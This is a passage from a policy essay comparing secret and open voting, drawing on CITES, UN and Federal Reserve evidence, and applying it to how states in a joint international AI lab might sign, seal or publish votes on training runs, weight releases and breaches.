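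Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025) identifies 12 secret ballots, all on proposals to change the species lists, and a separate Bulletin report adds a thirteenth. The summary gives totals for 19 votes on such proposals, so about two-thirds of them were secret. Under the treaty's rules, however, secret ballots "shall not normally be used" for matters other than elections and the choice of host countries.

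Secrecy has also spread to new subjects. Six of the 13 votes concerned aquatic animals, and three concerned ivory or rhinoceroses. The other four concerned the striped hyena, the peregrine falcon, a group of tarantulas, and guggul, a shrub used in incense and traditional medicine.

Most of the results were lopsided. Japan requested the secret ballot on eels, and the proposal to protect them lost by 100 votes to 35. Saint Lucia requested one on the oceanic whitetip shark, and the proposal to ban its trade passed by 110 to 22. Secrecy probably did not change either result. But the proposal to control trade in guggul passed by 79 votes to 39, with exactly the number of yes votes it needed, so any one of those 79 states could have defeated it by voting no. No one can tell whether pressure would have made one do so in an open vote.

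The members' two votes on six species of sea cucumber come closer to a comparison of open and secret voting. In the first vote, which was apparently open, 50 states supported trade controls and 76 opposed them. A week later, supporters offered to delay the controls by 24 months, and the members voted again in secret. This time 59 states voted for the controls and 72 against, so support rose from 40% to 45%. Some states may have felt freer to vote yes in secret, but the delay may also have persuaded them.

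Abstentions made up 7% of the votes in the 13 secret ballots and 14% in the other six votes. States may abstain in open votes to avoid offending anyone, which would explain the difference. However, four of those six votes concerned rattlesnakes or trees, and many governments may have had no opinion. If openness did double abstentions, the effect would matter more at the lab, where an abstention counts as a refusal, than at CITES, which excludes abstentions when it calculates a majority.

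### Aid that follows the vote

The CITES record shows when governments want secrecy, but not how much anyone would pay to influence their votes. Economists have looked for such payments in foreign aid records.

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth*, compared the American aid each developing country received while it held a rotating seat on the UN Security Council with what it received at other times between 1946 and 2001. The ten rotating seats have two-year terms. A country cannot serve two terms in a row, so its departure does not depend on its popularity or its needs.

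American aid rose by 59% on average when a country joined the UN Security Council. Aid from the UN rose by 8%, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect. Kuziemko and Werker then counted *New York Times* articles that mentioned the council to identify the years when a vote was probably worth most. American aid to council members rose by nearly 170% in the third of years with the most coverage and did not rise in the third with the least. A typical member could expect an extra $16 million from the United States, or $45 million in an important year.

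The extra aid began in the year a country was elected to the council and largely disappeared once its term ended. This timing makes innocent explanations less likely. If a seat had only drawn attention to a country's poverty, the extra aid should have continued after the country left. Vreeland and Dreher also conclude that council members are more likely to receive financial favours.

Kuziemko and Werker did not test whether the money changed votes. They could not observe how a country would have voted without it, and governments rarely put a resolution to a vote when they expect to lose. Council members vote openly on resolutions, so a donor can see how a recipient voted. Yemen, for example, lost American aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War.

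The UN General Assembly votes openly on resolutions. In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (2008), Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele compared American aid to 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 with how often those countries voted with the United States. They found strong evidence that aid bought agreement, particularly grants without conditions and money paid straight into government budgets. Governments can spend these kinds of aid most freely, which makes them the most useful as bribes. The researchers found no comparable pattern for other large donors.

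Accusations of vote buying are common at the International Whaling Commission, where critics say Japan has used aid to win small countries' support for whaling. The commission decides whaling questions by open vote. In 2001 a Japanese fisheries official, Masayuki Komatsu, told an Australian broadcaster that aid was one of Japan's main tools for gaining support. In *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* (2007), Andrew Miller and Nives Dolšak found an association between Japanese aid and votes for Japan's position.

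Yet Japan has repeatedly asked the commission to use secret ballots, and it supported them at CITES in 2013. If secrecy made bought votes worthless, a government that relied on buying them should oppose it. Japan may expect to gain more votes by hiding its supporters from Western governments and campaigners than it loses through broken promises. It may also buy fewer votes than its critics believe. Either way, Japan's position gives reason to doubt that secrecy is a simple cure for bribery.

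These studies suggest that donors pay for influence where they can see the votes. But none of the studies compares open votes with secret ones, so they cannot show how much less donors would pay if the votes were secret.

### Promises that nobody could check

Governments can break voting promises undetected in Security Council elections, because the General Assembly fills the rotating seats by secret ballot. In October 1996, Australia, Portugal and Sweden competed for two seats. Australian diplomats expected to win because other governments had promised them votes. A seat required 119 votes. Sweden won one with 153, while Portugal received 112 and Australia 91. Portugal then beat Australia by 124 to 57 on the second ballot. Australia's ambassador, Richard Butler, blamed the "rotten lying bastards" who had promised their votes and not delivered them.

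Australia could not identify the governments that had broken their promises. With an open vote, it could have compared the list of promises with the list of votes, and a government that had promised its vote to all three candidates would have had to break one of those promises publicly. The drop of 34 votes between the ballots is weaker evidence of bad faith, because some governments may have thought their promise covered only the first round.

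The main argument for secrecy is that a vote buyer, like Australia, cannot check whether promised votes were cast. But secrecy also weakens honest bargains. Suppose one member of the lab agrees to support a test if another will vote for stricter monitoring the following week. If both ballots are secret, neither can be sure that the other kept its word. They would do better to put both measures into a single proposal, so that neither measure could pass alone.

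Money still seems to help in these elections. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more foreign aid are more likely to win a seat. This may be partly because large donors have more embassies and better-known diplomats. But a donor can also buy general goodwill that does not depend on proof of any one vote. In *When UN Elections Were Once Tainted by Trade-Offs*, Deen (2026) recounts how an Asian country agreed to pay for a project in the Maldives and asked in return for the country's vote at the UN whenever the Maldives had no national interest at stake.

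A government that expects more projects may keep a promise about its vote even when the ballot is secret. Patrons of the lab's members could make similar arrangements, and secrecy would not prevent them.

### Committees whose members want to look competent

Economists have studied public voting more closely in committees of individuals than among states. Gilat Levy's *Decision Making in Committees* (2007) models members who have private information about a proposal and want outsiders to think them competent. If votes are public, a member can show independent judgment by voting against what outsiders expected. If only the result is public, she gets little credit for doing so, and Levy shows that she tends to vote for whichever outcome the voting rule favours. So when a reform needs a supermajority, members vote against it more often in secret than in public.

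The lab's threshold favours refusal, so if its members behaved like those in Levy's model, secrecy would make them more cautious and naming the states would lead to more approvals. Micali and colleagues predicted the opposite, that people who can remain anonymous will approve things they should not. The predictions assume different audiences. The members in Levy's model want to impress observers who judge their ability, whereas Micali and colleagues imagine officers who fear punishment for theft. Levy also finds that secrecy can produce better decisions than openness if it is paired with the right voting rule, so the lab should decide on its threshold and its secrecy together.

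In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the US Federal Reserve disclosed that it had kept transcripts of its interest-rate meetings. Most participants had thought that staff erased the recordings after writing the minutes. The Fed then adopted a rule of publishing the transcripts after five years. This created a natural experiment, because researchers can compare what members said before and after they knew their words would be made public.

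In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage examined how often members of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee disagreed aloud with the chairman's proposals on interest rates. They found that members became less willing to do so after the Federal Reserve decided in 1993 to publish transcripts of the committee's meetings.

In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to identify the topics and style of each member's remarks. They compared newer members with experienced ones because, in theory, newcomers have more reason to worry about their reputations. After the change, newcomers brought more data to the discussion of the economy, which suggests that they prepared more carefully. When discussing what to do about interest rates, they engaged less with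 their colleagues and sounded more like the chairman. Their remarks also had more influence on what others said later, which suggests that better preparation outweighed the conformity.

The Fed already published the names of members who voted against a decision, so the experiment concerned debate rather than voting. It therefore supports private discussions more directly than it supports secret ballots. The lab could publish the votes but keep the discussion beforehand private so that delegates can still speak freely.

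The members of the Fed's committee changed their behaviour even though nobody outside would read their words for five years. Under the proposal to reveal the lab's votes on a fixed date, governments would probably also vote differently than they would in permanent secrecy, even if that date were five years away.

### Delegates who follow instructions

These findings apply only partly to governments. A central banker at a meeting is usually giving her own opinion, but an ambassador often reads out a position that a ministry settled days earlier. The ambassador may care less about appearing clever than about following her instructions. If publicity makes governments argue less frankly, the effect will be mainly on the talks between ministries before the vote.

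Governments conform for different reasons too. Deen quotes a message that Sri Lanka's foreign ministry sent to new UN delegates in case they faced a surprise vote without instructions. It told them to check how Yugoslavia, seated on one side, and India, on the other, were voting. If both ambassadors were leaving the hall, the Sri Lankans should follow them to the toilet. The delegates would be copying allies to avoid a diplomatic mistake, whereas the Fed's newcomers were probably protecting their own reputations. A secret ballot would prevent both kinds of copying, but the Sri Lankans would have to guess what their ministry wanted.

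Delegates often went to the toilet during a vote, according to Deen, because they had no instructions or did not want to anger an aid donor by voting as they thought right. A missing delegation makes little difference in the General Assembly, which decides by a majority of the votes cast, but seven missing delegations at the lab would block any request.

Delegates also have interests of their own, as central bankers do. The Chronicle, a Zimbabwean newspaper, reports complaints from southern African countries that outsiders pay CITES delegates' air fares, hotel bills and children's university fees, give them cash, and coach them on how to vote. The treaty's secretariat has asked for formal complaints with evidence. If such payments occur, there is a real risk that delegates will sell their votes in a secret ballot.

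Studies of individuals are a better guide to how a delegate might behave in the booth than to how a government decides its position. Evidence from treaty meetings is closer to the lab's situation but weaker, because nobody chose at random which votes would be secret. Governments ask for secrecy when they expect pressure, so simply comparing open and secret votes mixes the effect of secrecy with the effect of the disputes that prompted it.

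### An experiment that could settle the question

CITES could remove that problem by deciding at random whether to hold a secret ballot each time 11 states wanted one. But support for proposals varies widely, from 21% to 86% in the secret ballots of 2025, and this would hide all but very large effects. CITES would need about 190 votes to have a good chance of detecting a shift of ten percentage points, which would take about 30 years at the 2025 rate of 19 votes on species per meeting.

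Drawing lots among the states would be much faster. Before each vote, a random half of the delegations would learn through the electronic system that the screen would show their choice, and the others that theirs would remain secret. Everyone would then vote at the same moment on the same question, and the system would publish a separate total for each half. With about 130 states voting on 19 proposals, a single meeting would probably be enough to detect a six-point gap between the halves.

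Opposing pressures could cancel out in those totals. If Japan pushed ten states towards a no and campaigners pushed ten others towards a yes, visible and hidden votes might have the same average. The researchers would therefore need separate totals for groups such as the recipients of Japanese aid, with each group large enough that no one could work out a state's vote from the total. They should also record the aid each country receives over the next few years, to see whether donors rewarded visible votes more than hidden ones.

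Delegates whose votes are hidden would have to be unable to prove how they voted, or the experiment would underestimate the effect of secrecy. A delegate who votes at a desk in a crowded hall can show his screen to a neighbour, which a supervised booth is meant to prevent. The members would also have to change their rules to allow the experiment, and since 2013 such a change has required a two-thirds majority.

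## Which decisions of a joint AI lab need which protection

A joint lab would have to choose its voting rules long before anyone ran such an experiment. Existing designs for labs and chips of this kind specify who may sign and how many must agree, but include little about who should see the votes.

### Chips that obey a quorum of states

The most detailed plans for letting states govern AI with cryptographic signatures concern computer chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure beside a second processor that checks the chip's work against a set of rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states" could control the rules. The chips could also block a large training run from starting until several states had approved it.

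*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains how states would change the rules. Manufacturers would build the public keys of a few approvers, probably major states or blocs, into every chip. New rules would take effect only if all the approvers signed them. Each set of rules would expire, for example after three months, and a chip without a valid replacement would lock down. A smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, could extend the current rules, so that no single approver could shut down the whole industry by withholding its signature.

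The main alternative is a vote that requires a large fraction of states to agree. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block a change by themselves, since the others could otherwise write rules that slow down one country's chips. At the example lab, blocking a change would take seven of the 15 votes.

In their account of signing, Aarne and Petrie do not discuss whether outsiders should see who signed. Showing who signed makes no difference when every approver must sign, because a valid update proves that they all agreed, but it does matter for extensions. Aarne and Petrie warn that an approver could sign stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If any two of five approvers could sign an extension with a private threshold signature, an inspector who found a secret extension could not tell which two had signed it. Aarne and Petrie's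 suggested remedies include requiring more signatures for an extension and making chips report which rules they are running.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives sample code for checking an update. The chip receives a list of signers with a separate signature from each, ignores duplicates and unauthorized names, and accepts the update once it has counted enough signers. This resembles the basic solution of Micali and colleagues, so votes on updates to these chips would be open by default, whether or not Petrie and Aarne intended that. But each state signs only a fingerprint of the update, not the list of co-signers, so whoever delivers the update could leave out the names of any signers beyond the number required.

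Nobody has built such a system for training runs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and gave joint cryptographic control of training runs the lowest of four feasibility ratings, "speculative". Ansari's list of open questions includes how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories and what to do when one of them does not respond, but it does not include ballot secrecy.

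### Plans for joint labs

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project with nine founding members to build artificial general intelligence. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders a combined 15%, and votes would be proportional to equity. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders would also share control of the encrypted weights, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to decrypt them.

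Forethought does not specify whether votes would be secret or recorded. A secret ballot could hide only the smaller members' votes. The United States holds 52% of the vote, so the result of any ordinary question would reveal how it voted. Major decisions need two-thirds, which the other members cannot reach without the United States, so any that passed would reveal its consent.

The design would also let six of the nine founders decrypt the weights without the United States, although they could never win a vote to release them. Forethought wants the divided key to guard against an American takeover of the project, but dividing the key would also let the other keyholders ignore the result of a vote.

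*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes a partnership of mid-sized AI powers designed to avoid the slow consensus that has hampered some earlier joint projects. It leaves the founders to decide whether to license models or release them openly, and it doesn't propose a voting rule or take a position on secrecy.

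*Building CERN for AI*, a European plan from CFG, would have a board of national representatives appoint the director and approve major decisions about scaling up and sharing models. CFG argues that the public should be able to hold these representatives accountable for strategic decisions but not for daily ones. Voters could hardly do that without knowing how their representative voted on those strategic decisions.

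*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose executive council would start with two members, the United States and China. Either could veto the decisions of a technical body. They could hide a veto from the public but not from each other, because the member that had not cast it would know the other had.

Two proposals from 2026 call for more openness but do not settle how much of a vote to disclose. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would require several parties to authorize any remote throttling of chips and would record every governance action in tamper-evident logs open to independent auditors. It does not specify whether a log entry would contain each state's vote or only the result. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) recommends that committees with veto power publish their decisions and reasons, but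 its example is a university committee that can block research with five of eight votes. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls the conflict between transparency and privacy in governing AI development an open problem.

### Decisions the lab can take back

Secrecy does the least harm when the lab can correct a mistake. If a university asks for a month's access to the model and then abuses it, the lab can withdraw that access. Member states do not need to vote on such requests. CFG would keep its board out of daily operations, and the example lab could likewise let staff decide requests under published rules and log which official approved each one. A member might still worry that staff were rejecting its universities for political reasons, so the lab should have to explain each refusal.

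Electing a director is also reversible, since members can choose someone else when the term ends, or sooner if the treaty allows it. Until then, the winner controls jobs and contracts and may hold a grudge against states that backed a rival. Other members lose little by not knowing who voted for whom, though a parliament may want to know how its own government voted. A secret ballot in a supervised room suits this decision best. Key shares would also be awkward for an election with several candidates.

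A large training run is harder to classify. The lab can stop it and delete the model, but someone may steal the model first, and the lab cannot recover the money it spent or make its researchers forget what they learned. A rival power that feels threatened by the run may retaliate against the states that approved it, but a reckless run could do great harm. The votes should therefore stay sealed, and investigators should open them only if the run causes serious harm.

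The treaty would have to define "large" carefully, or a bare majority could divide one run into several small ones that need no vote. Petrie and Aarne suggest chips that count computing operations and delay the reuse of earlier results. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a delay of three months, reaching ten times the limit would take at least 30 months.

Stopping a run needs a different rule from starting one. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres. A state that used one would be acting alone, and the others would need to know immediately which state it was so they could ask what danger it had seen.

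### Decisions with lasting effects

Once someone outside the lab has a copy of the weights, the lab can't get it back. People in every country may have to live with the consequences, so they have a strong claim to know which governments agreed to share them. But because the stakes are so high, governments also face the strongest threats and bribes over this decision, and a state that refuses may need the most protection.

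A separate ballot could protect refusals better than an accountable signature does. The locked machine could publish the names of the states that voted yes if the release passed, and destroy the ballots if it failed. A powerful state that wanted the release would then learn who had refused only if the release passed. It might still punish them as a warning, so the ballot would reduce the pressure to vote yes but not remove it. States that voted yes would get no protection once a release passed.

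The lab could also share a model in a way that it can reverse. Petrie and colleagues describe encrypting a model so that only approved chips can decrypt it, which lets another country use the model without being able to copy it. If those chips needed a new licence every three months, the lab could end the other country's access by not renewing the licences. The decision to share would then be closer to a decision to start a training run, and the votes could stay sealed unless something went wrong.

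Members can restore a safety rule a week after relaxing it, but a model trained in between may remain in use. The case for naming states when they vote to relax a rule is strong because, as the European Union argued at CITES, outsiders need to see whether governments apply the agreed criteria. The danger of rules being secretly extended is another reason to name them.

Naming voters would also show who was blocking stricter rules. Aarne and Petrie point out that when all approvers must agree, the one most willing to take risks determines how strict the rules can be. Identifying who blocked a rule would require a recorded vote that includes refusals, because a blocked update never receives a signature.

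### Finding a member in breach

Under Forethought's plan, a state found to have broken the treaty can lose its good standing and be cut out of AI-related trade. The members can later withdraw the finding, but that does not restore the lost trade. The accused state has a reason to punish those that voted against it, but it also has a fair claim to know whether they were biased.

An open vote of this kind can attract pressure. In February 2006 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. India voted in favour. It was seeking a nuclear agreement with the United States, and the American ambassador had warned publicly that the agreement would probably fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. Because the vote was open, the United States could check how India voted, though India might have voted the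 same way in secret. *The Open-Weight Paradox* takes this board as a model for responding to serious violations of AI rules.

The lab could ask an independent panel to publish its evidence and reasons, then let every member except the accused state vote in secret on whether to accept the panel's finding. The accused state could challenge the evidence without knowing how each member voted. But a hostile bloc could still accept a weak finding, or the accused state's allies could reject a strong one, without explaining why.

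If the members suspended the state, they would also have to take away its vote. With separate signing keys, the machine could remove the state's key from its list. With shares of a common key, the other members would have to create new shares and destroy their old ones, because any nine old shares would still work.

### Where the four positions agree

For each decision, the table lists the rule that seems to fit best and how supporters of each of the four positions would probably react.

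| Decision | Suggested rule | Name the states | Hide them | Hide, but allow tracing | Separate ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine access | Staff apply published rules and keep a log | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Electing a director | Secret ballot | Accept, if parliaments can learn their own state's vote | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Changing safety rules | Recorded vote | Accept | Divided | Prefer a delay | Accept |
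| Starting a large training run | Sealed votes, opened after serious harm | Object | Object | Accept | Accept |
| Releasing or copying weights | Names published only if the release passes | Accept | Object | Prefer to wait for harm | Accept |
| Finding a member in breach | Published evidence, then a secret vote | Object | Accept | Prefer sealed votes | Accept |

People who want a separate ballot can accept every row, because a ballot can be open, sealed or secret. The other three groups would still disagree about training runs, weights and breaches, where retaliation and unaccountable decisions could do the most harm.

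Members would also argue about which row a request belongs in. A majority that wanted to give the weights to a friendly company might call it routine access. The treaty could avoid this if it defined each decision by its technical effects, such as whether weights leave the machine. Petrie and Aarne's chips could already require more signatures for some types of update than for others. The lab's machine could similarly apply a different disclosure rule to each type of decision.

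### A deployment that causes a blackout

Suppose States 1 to 10 approve a plan to let the lab's model help balance electricity grids, and the other five refuse. Three months later the model makes an error that cuts off power in a non-member country for two days, and hospital patients there die. The lab shuts the model down, and State 4 then denies having approved the plan.

With any of the four designs, investigators would want to see the order and the safety evaluation that members received before voting, since these show whether anyone could have foreseen the error. The design determines what investigators could learn about the votes.

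| Design | What the public learns | What other members learn | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable signature | States 1 to 10 approved | The same | The same, with proof |
| Private threshold signature | At least nine states approved | The same, plus the co-signers' names under some signing methods | Whatever the combiner and the states' own devices have recorded |
| TAPS | At least nine states approved | The same, until a trace | Nine names, if enough states agree to a trace |
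| Separate ballot | The plan passed, and certain keyholders carried it out | The same | Individual votes, if the treaty lets trustees open them |

With an accountable signature, State 4 would have to claim that someone stole its key. Petrie and Aarne note that anyone can show a signature to prove that a state signed, but that proving it did not sign would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key. Investigators would therefore examine those devices. If they confirmed a theft, the plan would still have had the nine genuine approvals it needed. If only nine states had signed, the theft would have supplied the deciding approval, and the deployment would have lacked the consent that the treaty requires.

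With a private threshold signature, nobody could use the signature to disprove State 4's denial. The five states that refused might convince investigators of this by opening their own records. Investigators would then know that at least nine of the remaining ten had approved. If each state had been equally likely to vote either way, the chance that State 4 had approved would be 91%. But each of the ten could claim to be the one that had not. A truthful State 4 would be no better off, because the signature would not show whether a thief had used its share.

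With a TAPS, investigators could ask for a trace. If tracing required seven shares of the tracing key, the five states that refused to approve the action would need help from two of the ten that approved it. State 4 would look guilty if it refused to help. If a trace named State 4 and came with proof of correct decryption, State 4 could only claim that its key had been stolen. But the combiner needed only nine of the ten signatures. If it had left out State 4's, the trace would not name State 4 and would seem to confirm its false denial.

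With a separate ballot, the public would see the keyholders' names on the order. State 12 might be one of them and be blamed for a decision it had voted against, even though the treaty required it to sign. State 4 could not deny having voted, because its ballot carries its signature, but it could deny having voted yes. If the machine had destroyed the ballots, nobody could establish how State 4 had voted. Even its own government might have only its delegate's word.

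If the lab had kept the sealed ballots, the trustees could open State 4's ballot and prove that it had voted yes. They could also open State 12's ballot and clear that state. An accountable signature could clear State 12 only if the lab had also collected signed refusals. If the machine held a required share of the election key, it could limit the trustees to opening ballots on the disputed order.
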